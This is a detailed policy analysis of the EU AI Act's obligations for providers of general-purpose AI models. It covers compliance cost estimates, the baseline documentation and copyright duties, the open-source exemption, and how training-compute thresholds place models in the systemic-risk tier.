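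Two days after the December deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model that matched GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* uses it to argue that safety duties should cover every foundation model. According to the post, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP already carry serious risks, such as help with malware or biological terrorism, and a baseline of transparency and copyright rules is "a tiger too toothless". Its legal argument draws on the economic concept of the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. A developer can repair a flaw once, while leaving it in place would force a thousand customers to work around it.

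Bruegel accepts part of the case for separating these duties. It wanted every provider to identify risks, test its models and document them, because even a small firm's model can end up in a high-risk product, but it proposed less rigorous testing for models without systemic risk. The adopted baseline requires documentation but little risk identification or testing.

How far the duties should reach therefore depends heavily on their cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text then under discussion. It assumed that a developer would add five people for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, pay for outside evaluation, and spend €360,000 on documentation and a quality management system. The euro totals below are the sum of these three costs.

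| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter binding rules for models at or above 10^24 FLOP. Verfassungsblog cites a similar figure of roughly 1% and concludes that smaller developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford the cost.

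Small developers could face a heavier burden than estimated. Compliance costs hardly rise with model size, so their share of the investment grows quickly as models get cheaper. The same €0.82 million bill would be about a sixth of the budget for a €5 million model. The Future Society also assumed €41 million in staff costs for every model, a figure it derived from OpenAI's 2022 spending. That is two-thirds of the total investment in a model at 10^24 FLOP. If a start-up spent a tenth as much on staff, the compliance share would rise from 1.34% to roughly 3.5%. The investment also includes buying chips that a developer can reuse. As a share of the $100 million or more that GPT-4 cost to train, its compliance bill would be closer to 1% than to 0.22%.

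Above 10^25 FLOP, compliance would still be a modest expense even if it cost several times more. Between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the estimates support Verfassungsblog's position, since a few percent is a tolerable price for basic testing. They do not support imposing the same duties on every model, and a volunteer project could not pay the compliance costs at all. These conclusions rest on calculations that The Future Society itself described as back-of-the-envelope, made before any technical standards for Article 28b existed.

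Later research has not improved much on these estimates. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs up to 17% of an AI system's total expense (2021) and up to €400,000 for some types of system (2024). Both figures are for finished AI systems, not for the duties of model providers.

### Smaller and European developers

In DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 industry representatives warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. They wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency and said that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". But the company in their example sells a product and might well build it on somebody else's model, so its costs are a reason to make the model's developer help more.

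Exempting developers leaves the work of compliance to others. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, argues that the plan of France, Germany and Italy would have moved the costs and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies. Some smaller businesses agreed. Stanford CRFM noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized digital companies, wanted requirements for foundation models. European industry thus had at least two sets of interests, those of a few model developers and those of the many more firms that would buy from them. Lighter duties for developers also help American and Chinese companies as much as European ones, because the same rules apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU.

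Tiers are an attempt to satisfy both groups. Buyers get documentation from every developer, while the largest burdens fall on a tiny number of wealthy companies, as Marcus stressed in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, supported tiers but objected that the heavier rules could also catch a start-up trying to challenge the leaders. It suggested letting a small company or research group that releases an advanced open-source model apply for a waiver of certain duties. The final law has no such waiver for the upper tier, even for small providers.

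European developers seem to have accepted the result. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but that it was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). The model duties did not apply until that August, so he was predicting how compliance would go. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, likewise expected that the baseline duties would not seriously hinder development. Genna was less sure about the upper tier, where much depends on how strictly the AI Office judges adversarial tests.

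### Does the risk lie in the application?

Mensch had earlier made a more fundamental objection in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), comparing Mistral's models to a programming language and saying that safety is the job of the people who build applications with them. The following month, in a passage Willison (2023) quotes, Mensch noted that governments ban malware written in the programming language C but don't ban C itself. Italy, France and Germany based their November paper on the same view.

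The comparison with C is partly right, since most software that people write in C is harmless and the language's designers could not have supervised its uses. But unlike C, a language model can teach someone how to write malware or write it for them, and its developer can train it to refuse such requests.

Another reply is that every application built on a model inherits the model's faults. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* compares rules that cover only applications to inspecting a building's rooms one by one while ignoring a flaw in its design. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answers the claim that no other product is regulated at this level by pointing out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the models products in their own right.

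The Mozilla Foundation's position is the most convincing because it accepts that both sides are partly right, in that some risks come from the context of use and others from the development of the model. This also suggests why it makes sense to split the duties. Whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly depends heavily on how a company builds and uses it, so the model developer's main job is to provide information. If a model can help a stranger plan a cyberattack through any chatbot built on it, the developer has to test and limit the model itself, because no single application is the right place to deal with the problem.

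### A second set of tiers, and the example of platform law

Some critics accepted that models carry risks but thought the tiers did not belong in this law. Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023) reports the complaint that the tiers formed a "regulation within regulation". The Act already sorted AI by use, and the tiers sorted it again by power. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, likewise finds the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

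The complaint is accurate. As Punzi and colleagues point out, a company that develops a model and also sells a recruitment tool based on it has two sets of duties. It is less clear that this is a defect, because one set covers the model and the other covers the tool, and most companies will have only one of them. Bonat, Cavicchini and Valer compare uniform rules, self-regulation and tiers, and conclude that tiers fit a risk-based law best because they match the burden to the level of risk.

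The EU had also already taken a similar approach in the Digital Services Act. Bruegel cites the act's principle that duties should suit the "type, size and nature" of a service, and Genna thinks the Commission probably borrowed the tiers from the act.

The precedent is less useful for deciding which models belong in the upper tier. As Genna notes, lawmakers already understood the platform market when they wrote the Digital Services Act, so they could easily choose a threshold such as the number of users. The market for models was new, and the resulting definitions are nearly circular. Systemic risk comes from high-impact capabilities, and a model has these if it matches the most advanced models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it. Defenders can reply that a flexible category suits a fast-changing technology,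 though it leaves developers more dependent on the Commission's judgement.

The two laws also mean different things by systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares the Digital Services Act with the Code of Practice, which names four specific risks for the upper tier: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation overlaps much with the platform law, and only it touches on fundamental rights, to a very limited extent. Stanford CRFM had urged the EU to follow the platform law more closely and assign models to the upper tier by their effect on people's lives. Under that approach, a mediocre model with 50 million European users would have the heavier duties, while a highly capable one with a few thousand users might not.

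## What must every provider of a general-purpose model do?

Article 53 states the four baseline duties briefly. Much of the detail comes from Commission guidelines, a template and the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code's Transparency chapter covers the documentation for authorities and downstream providers, and its Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Signing the Code is optional, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

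### Which models count

Under the Act's definition, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently, however the provider distributes it. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using only for research, development or prototyping.

That definition may leave a small developer unsure whether its model is general enough, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP that triggers the presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier.

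The Commission started from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so compute can stand for both. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a billion parameters would then reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^23.

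The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research. The higher threshold still covers many developers besides the famous ones. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

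Some models pass the test but are too narrow to meet the legal definition. The Commission gives several examples, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that can only transcribe speech generates text, but it falls outside the rules because it performs a narrow set of tasks. Models that can only read text aloud, write songs or sharpen images are excluded for the same reason. (The Commission treats the image sharpener as passing the test, although the test as written covers only images made from text.) A chess or weather model fails the test because it generates neither language nor pictures. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

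The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, so a provider that disagrees should expect to have to defend its interpretation.

### Who the provider is

The provider is normally the developer. A platform such as Hugging Face does not become a provider by hosting someone else's model. The duties apply once a company supplies a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, whether through a programming interface, a download, a chatbot or a phone app. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

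The Commission's guidelines extend this to two less obvious cases. A company that uses its model only for internal processes can be covered if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer can also become a provider through a customer's actions. Suppose a Canadian developer licenses a model to a Korean firm, which builds an app on it and sells the app in the EU. The Canadian developer is the provider unless it has clearly excluded the model's distribution and use there. If it has, the Korean firm becomes the provider.

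Far more companies adapt existing models than train their own from scratch. They usually adapt them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The European Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

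If a model was originally trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is a third of that, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A software firm that fine-tunes the model on legal contracts using 5 × 10^22 FLOP does not become a provider, but a company that trains it further on a large collection of Japanese text using 3 × 10^23 FLOP does. Since the number of parameters usually stays the same, a third of the compute means roughly a third as much data as in the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses much less, and the Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

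The new provider's baseline duties cover only the modification. It documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it added. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the modified one is too, and the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

The rule has an awkward fallback for companies that do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For them, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22), or a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model is in the upper tier. Under this fallback, the firm with the legal contracts, at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, would count as a provider, although it would be well below the threshold if it knew the original model's training compute. The Code of Practice does little to help, because its documentation form does not give customers that figure.

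Compute is also a poor guide to some dangerous changes. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, such as its refusal to help with weapons, with a tiny fraction of the original training compute. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat whoever does this as a provider, but a company that relies on the one-third figure would not expect that.

### Technical documentation for the authorities

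Section 1 of Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, inputs and outputs, release and licence. It must also explain how it designed the training process, why it made the main choices, what data it used, and how it obtained and selected that data. Finally, it must state the training compute and the known or estimated energy consumption. Section 2 of the annex applies only to models with systemic risk.

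This documentation is not public, but the AI Office can request it, and national authorities can ask the Office to request it for them. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to have the documentation ready when they place the model on the market, update it when the model changes, and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release.

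The chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories may fill in to meet the commitment. The form recommends 20 words on the architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on measures against bias in the data. All the recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, and much of the rest of the form consists of figures and tick-boxes. A developer that has kept ordinary records could probably complete it in days, which supports Stanford CRFM's guess that documentation adds little technical work.

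Article 53 requires the documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but the form has no field for them. A signatory that only completes the form may therefore not comply with the article. According to the chapter, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Energy use is the hardest item to compare between companies. The form has a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, but a provider can write "N/A" if a cloud company or other supplier withholds critical information. Each provider also chooses how to measure it. Under Article 53, the Commission can prescribe a method by delegated act. In 2026 it consulted on how to measure energy use across the life of an AI model, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

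### Information for companies that build on the model

Downstream providers do not have to wait for an investigation. The model's provider must offer them a separate set of information, and it must let them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* gives the minimum contents:

- the tasks for which the provider intends the model, the kinds of system that can include it, and the acceptable use policy;
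- the release date, distribution methods and licence;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the hardware, software and instructions needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated them.

Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and the form reflects this by giving each audience a different level of detail.

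| Item in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Energy used in training | Included | Included | Not included |
| Types and origin of data | Included | Included | Included |
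| How the provider curated the data | Included | Included | Included |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Included | Included | Not included |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Included | Included | Not included |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Not included | Not included | Included |

Most of these differences are easy to defend, since a customer can use a model without knowing how much electricity its training took. The difference in the row on bias is harder to justify. The software company in the OECD essay, which builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4, would learn that the training data included crawled web pages and how OpenAI had cleaned them. It would not learn what OpenAI had done to find bias, although bias in the data is one of the things a recruitment tool's maker most needs to know about. This may account for some of the gaps that Punzi and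 colleagues found with their bank.

The Transparency chapter partly makes up for this. Signatories publish contact details for information requests. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must supply it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances and subject to trade secret protection. This gives the small firm a right to ask, which it usually couldn't get from a "take-it-or-leave-it" contract. It still has to know what to ask for, and the two companies may disagree about what is necessary.

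### The copyright policy

Since 2019, EU law has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights, which they must do in machine-readable form for online material. Under the policy that Article 53 requires, providers must in particular use state-of-the-art technology to detect and respect these opt-outs.

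The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) turns this into a set of working rules. Signatories put their policy in a single document that covers all their general-purpose models on the EU market, and they assign responsibility for it within the company. The other commitments concern four stages at which a provider might infringe copyright or have to answer for it:

- **Access.** Signatories do not circumvent technical protections such as paywalls, and they exclude piracy sites from their crawling, the automated copying of web pages.
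- **Opt-outs.** Their crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. According to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, they must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies have adopted or that are in wide use, and publish information about their crawlers.
- **Output.** Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* describes technical safeguards to stop a model from reproducing protected training material, along with a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms.
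- **Complaints.** Rightsholders get an electronic contact point and can complain if a signatory breaks the chapter's commitments.

Article 53 does not require a provider to publish its copyright policy. An author who suspects a company of ignoring an opt-out would depend on the crawler information, the complaints procedure and the public training summary. Having a policy also does not establish that the training was lawful. The Copyright chapter states that signatories must comply with each member state's copyright law before doing anything there that the law covers, and may be liable if they do not.

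A file such as robots.txt also works only for the person who controls the website. A photographer cannot use it to keep crawlers away from copies of their pictures on other people's sites, so protecting those copies depends largely on whether other kinds of opt-out become common.

### The public summary of training content

The training summary is the only public document of the four. Providers must complete the European Commission's three-part *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before placing a model on the market.

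The first part of the summary identifies the provider and the model and states the kinds and overall size of the training data. The second lists the data sources, including public and private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data generated by AI models. The third covers how the provider handled the data, including how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning after the main run.

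The requirements are most specific for web data. The provider must describe its crawlers, their behaviour and the period of collection, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

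This helps large publishers more than individual authors. A large news site is likely to be in the top 10%, so its publisher can check whether the company respected an opt-out. A small personal website probably won't be on the list, and its owner will learn only that the company crawled the web at a certain time. Disclosing every page would help rightsholders more, but it would also reveal much more about how a developer selects its data, which is one of the trade secrets that companies guard most closely.

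Early experience shows that the template is workable. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded five published summaries for completeness and quality. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, a model from the research project Swiss AI, which received top marks. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. Mozilla, which favours open-source AI, supported the research, and developers willing to publish early probably had less to hide than most. But the study is good evidence of how much work the template takes, because small research teams met its requirements.

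The same paper found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI by March 2026. In August 2026 the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### What open-source developers can skip

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the technical documentation for authorities or the information for downstream providers. Those outside the EU do not need a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory because, as the European Commission points out, an open release need not reveal how the developer complied with copyright law. Under the Code, a signatory that releases an open-source model must warn users in its documentation that they may not use the model to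 infringe copyright, according to Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act*.

The exemption has three conditions. First, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also include proportionate, safety-related limits on uses that pose a significant risk to the public. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a set number of users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required such an agreement above 700 million monthly users, so a model described as "open" does not necessarily qualify.

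The second condition is that the developer makes no money from access to the model. A developer fails this condition if commercial users have to pay, if the model works only with paid support, or if the model is available only on the developer's own website, where users must pay or see advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. The developer may still sell optional extras, such as a premium version alongside the free model.

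Third, the developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The Commission interprets this last item broadly, to include the model's capabilities and limitations, its types of input and output, and the technical means of building it into a product. Much of what Annex XII requires therefore becomes public, so the exemption deprives downstream providers of less information. They mainly lose information on how the developer curated its data.

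The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer could therefore face little paperwork for one open-source model and the heaviest duties in the Act for a larger version of it.

### Dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market from that day. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain an old model or make it "unlearn" material where this is impossible, where information on the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such case in the copyright policy and the summary.

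The later deadline may also cover some versions released after August 2025. The Commission treats the large pre-training run that gives a model its general abilities, and all later development by the same provider, as part of the same model. A version released in 2026 could therefore count as an old model if it was developed from a run whose first product was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell which run a new version comes from, so a missing summary does not always prove a breach.

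A company that significantly changes another company's old model does not appear to benefit from the delay. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the company's duties for its modification should apply from August 2025.

The baseline rules hardly changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that took effect in July, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but did not affect these duties. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53*, as amended up to 27 July 2026, shows no changes to the article. The guidelines also appear to be the same. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for their publication, but the Commission's own text is dated 18 July 2025, and Mayer Brown still describes the 10^23 FLOP test. There is no sign of a revised template either.

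## Which models count as posing systemic risk?

The provider of a general-purpose model has to make the first assessment of whether the model belongs in the upper tier, usually by estimating its training compute. The provider doesn't need a licence or an inspection to do this. The Commission becomes involved when a provider notifies it or disputes the result, or when the Commission decides on its own initiative to place a model in the upper tier.

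### What the Act means by systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model and their customers.

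Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this standard to rise as models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may not be in 2026.

Because of this comparison, a weaker model cannot pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense, whatever harm it does. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* objects that ordinary models can also cause large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output. The paper contrasts the Act with financial regulation, where systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system and regulators look at how one bank's failure spreads to others. By that standard, a mid-range model that hundreds of employers used to screen applicants could pose a systemic risk, since a single bias would affect hiring at all of them.

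The paper is right that the Act uses the term "systemic risk" unusually narrowly. But when Spain proposed an upper tier in October 2023, it was concerned with models so capable that people might not yet fully understand them, and the Act's definition fits that concern better than it fits the usual meaning of "systemic risk".

### Two routes into the upper tier

Under Article 51, a model can enter the upper tier through its capabilities or by designation. The capability route covers models with high-impact capabilities, which "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" are supposed to measure. The Commission has yet to specify those tools, so this route relies mostly on a presumption that models trained with more than a set amount of compute have such capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets that threshold at 10^25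 FLOP.

On the designation route, the Commission decides that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, support the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

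- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, along with the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU, including whether at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it, and the number of registered end users.

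Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so a model does not have to meet all of them. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which is relevant to the models behind AI agents.

The two routes leave a gap for highly capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and it matches the best models available. Under the wording of Article 51, the model is in the upper tier at once because it has high-impact capabilities. But the European Commission does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the systemic-risk duties unless it has designated their model. Small developers therefore don't have to keep comparing their models with the leading ones, but an efficiently trained model can in practice stay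 in the lower tier until the Commission notices and designates it.

### Counting the compute

The Act counts "cumulative" training compute, which includes more than one long training run. Recital 111 mentions pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning. In its guidelines the European Commission adopts a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They should include:

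- pre-training and any later training that changes the model's parameters;
- the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer throws away, so that a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100;
- the training of any earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or uses as a starting point.

They can leave out:

- tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
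- exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during fine-tuning;
- the training of the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

The exclusion for distillation may be the most important. A developer could train a small model on the output of a much larger one without counting any of the compute used to train the larger model. The developer would still have to count the compute used to generate that output if the output were private.

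Providers can choose how to estimate the total, and the guidelines describe two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the average share of peak speed that they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an unnamed language model took 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes that they ran at half that speed, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

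The architecture method counts the operations in the training process itself. In a forward pass, the model processes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. In a backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. For many language models the result is the familiar rule of thumb:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with roughly two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It overstates the compute of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

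GPT-3, the model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is above the 10^23 test for general-purpose models but only about a thirtieth of the amount that triggers the presumption. GPT-3 would therefore have only the baseline duties. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

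6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B has high-impact capabilities. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply.

Synthetic data can determine which tier a model between these two falls into. For example, a developer might train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, using 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then has a 405-billion-parameter model generate 5 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth and trains the smaller model on it. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so it adds 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the 500 billion tokens kept adds another 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

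| Model | Training compute that counts | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Baseline duties only |
| Hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Baseline duties only |
| The same model with public synthetic data | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Baseline duties only |
| The same model with private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to be in the upper tier |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to be in the upper tier |

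In this example, two identical models could end up in different tiers because one developer's synthetic data was publicly accessible and the other's was not. The Commission treats the two cases differently because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other text on the internet.

The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B is far enough above the threshold for this not to matter, but the margin could determine the tier of a model close to the threshold.

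### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Providers usually learn this before the model reaches the threshold. Companies reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative amount of computation before the run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then, and the Commission may be notified months before the model exists.

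If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute during training and throughout the model's life. A company that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve its reasoning would cross the threshold and have to notify then.

The notification can be short, but the provider must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it arrived at the estimate. Providers that were already training or planning such models when the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to notify.

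### Contesting the result

A provider can include arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The easier argument to make is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools they expect the model to use. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, taking into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that has mediocre scores has a much better chance than one trained with 10^26.

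A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification. As the training compute of the most advanced models rises further above 10^25 FLOP, more models will cross the threshold without matching them, and more providers will have good grounds to object to the classification. Each provider must still make its own case, because it bears the burden of proof.

A provider cannot avoid the upper tier by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The European Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still presents a systemic risk, though perhaps an acceptable one, and that the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk. This is sensible, since a provider that avoided the upper tier this way would no longer have a legal duty under Article 55 to maintain its safeguards.

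The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51, even if the provider contests the classification, and they end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision and let it respond and see the Commission's file. Even after accepting them, the Commission can reverse its decision or later designate the model under Annex XIII, and the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

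### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

The Act is ambiguous about whether advanced capabilities alone place a model in the upper tier, or whether the model must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). The answer determines which party bears the burden of proof and what it must prove.

Article 51 supports the view that high-impact capabilities are enough. A model with them "shall be classified" as having systemic risk, without a separate finding of risk. Recital 112, in the annotated version by the law firm Hannes Snellman, goes further and presumes that a model above the threshold has systemic risk.

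But Article 51 presumes only high-impact capabilities, not systemic risk, and a recital cannot override an article. Article 3(65) also adds conditions about impact and spread, which would have little effect if every highly capable model met them automatically. Article 52 gives the strongest support for a separate test because it lets a provider show that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, a right that would be pointless if the two were the same.

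The European Commission takes a position between these views. Capabilities are enough to put a model in the upper tier, and the absence of systemic risk is a defence that the provider has to prove. This fits the word "exceptionally" in Article 52 better than the alternatives. If the Commission had to prove systemic risk first, every provider of an advanced model could delay its duties until the Commission finished investigating, and the presumption would have very little effect.

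It is much less clear which providers could succeed with the defence. A provider would have to show that a model as capable as the best ones poses no systemic risk even without safeguards. Having few customers might not be enough, because foreseeable harm can satisfy Article 3(65) in place of reach. A model that could help a stranger build a weapon might meet the definition with only a few hundred users. Most providers will probably argue that their models are not among the most advanced.

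### Designation, and the case of ESM3

A designation based on the Annex XIII criteria takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no such right to the provider of a model that entered the upper tier through the presumption, even if the model has since fallen far behind its competitors.

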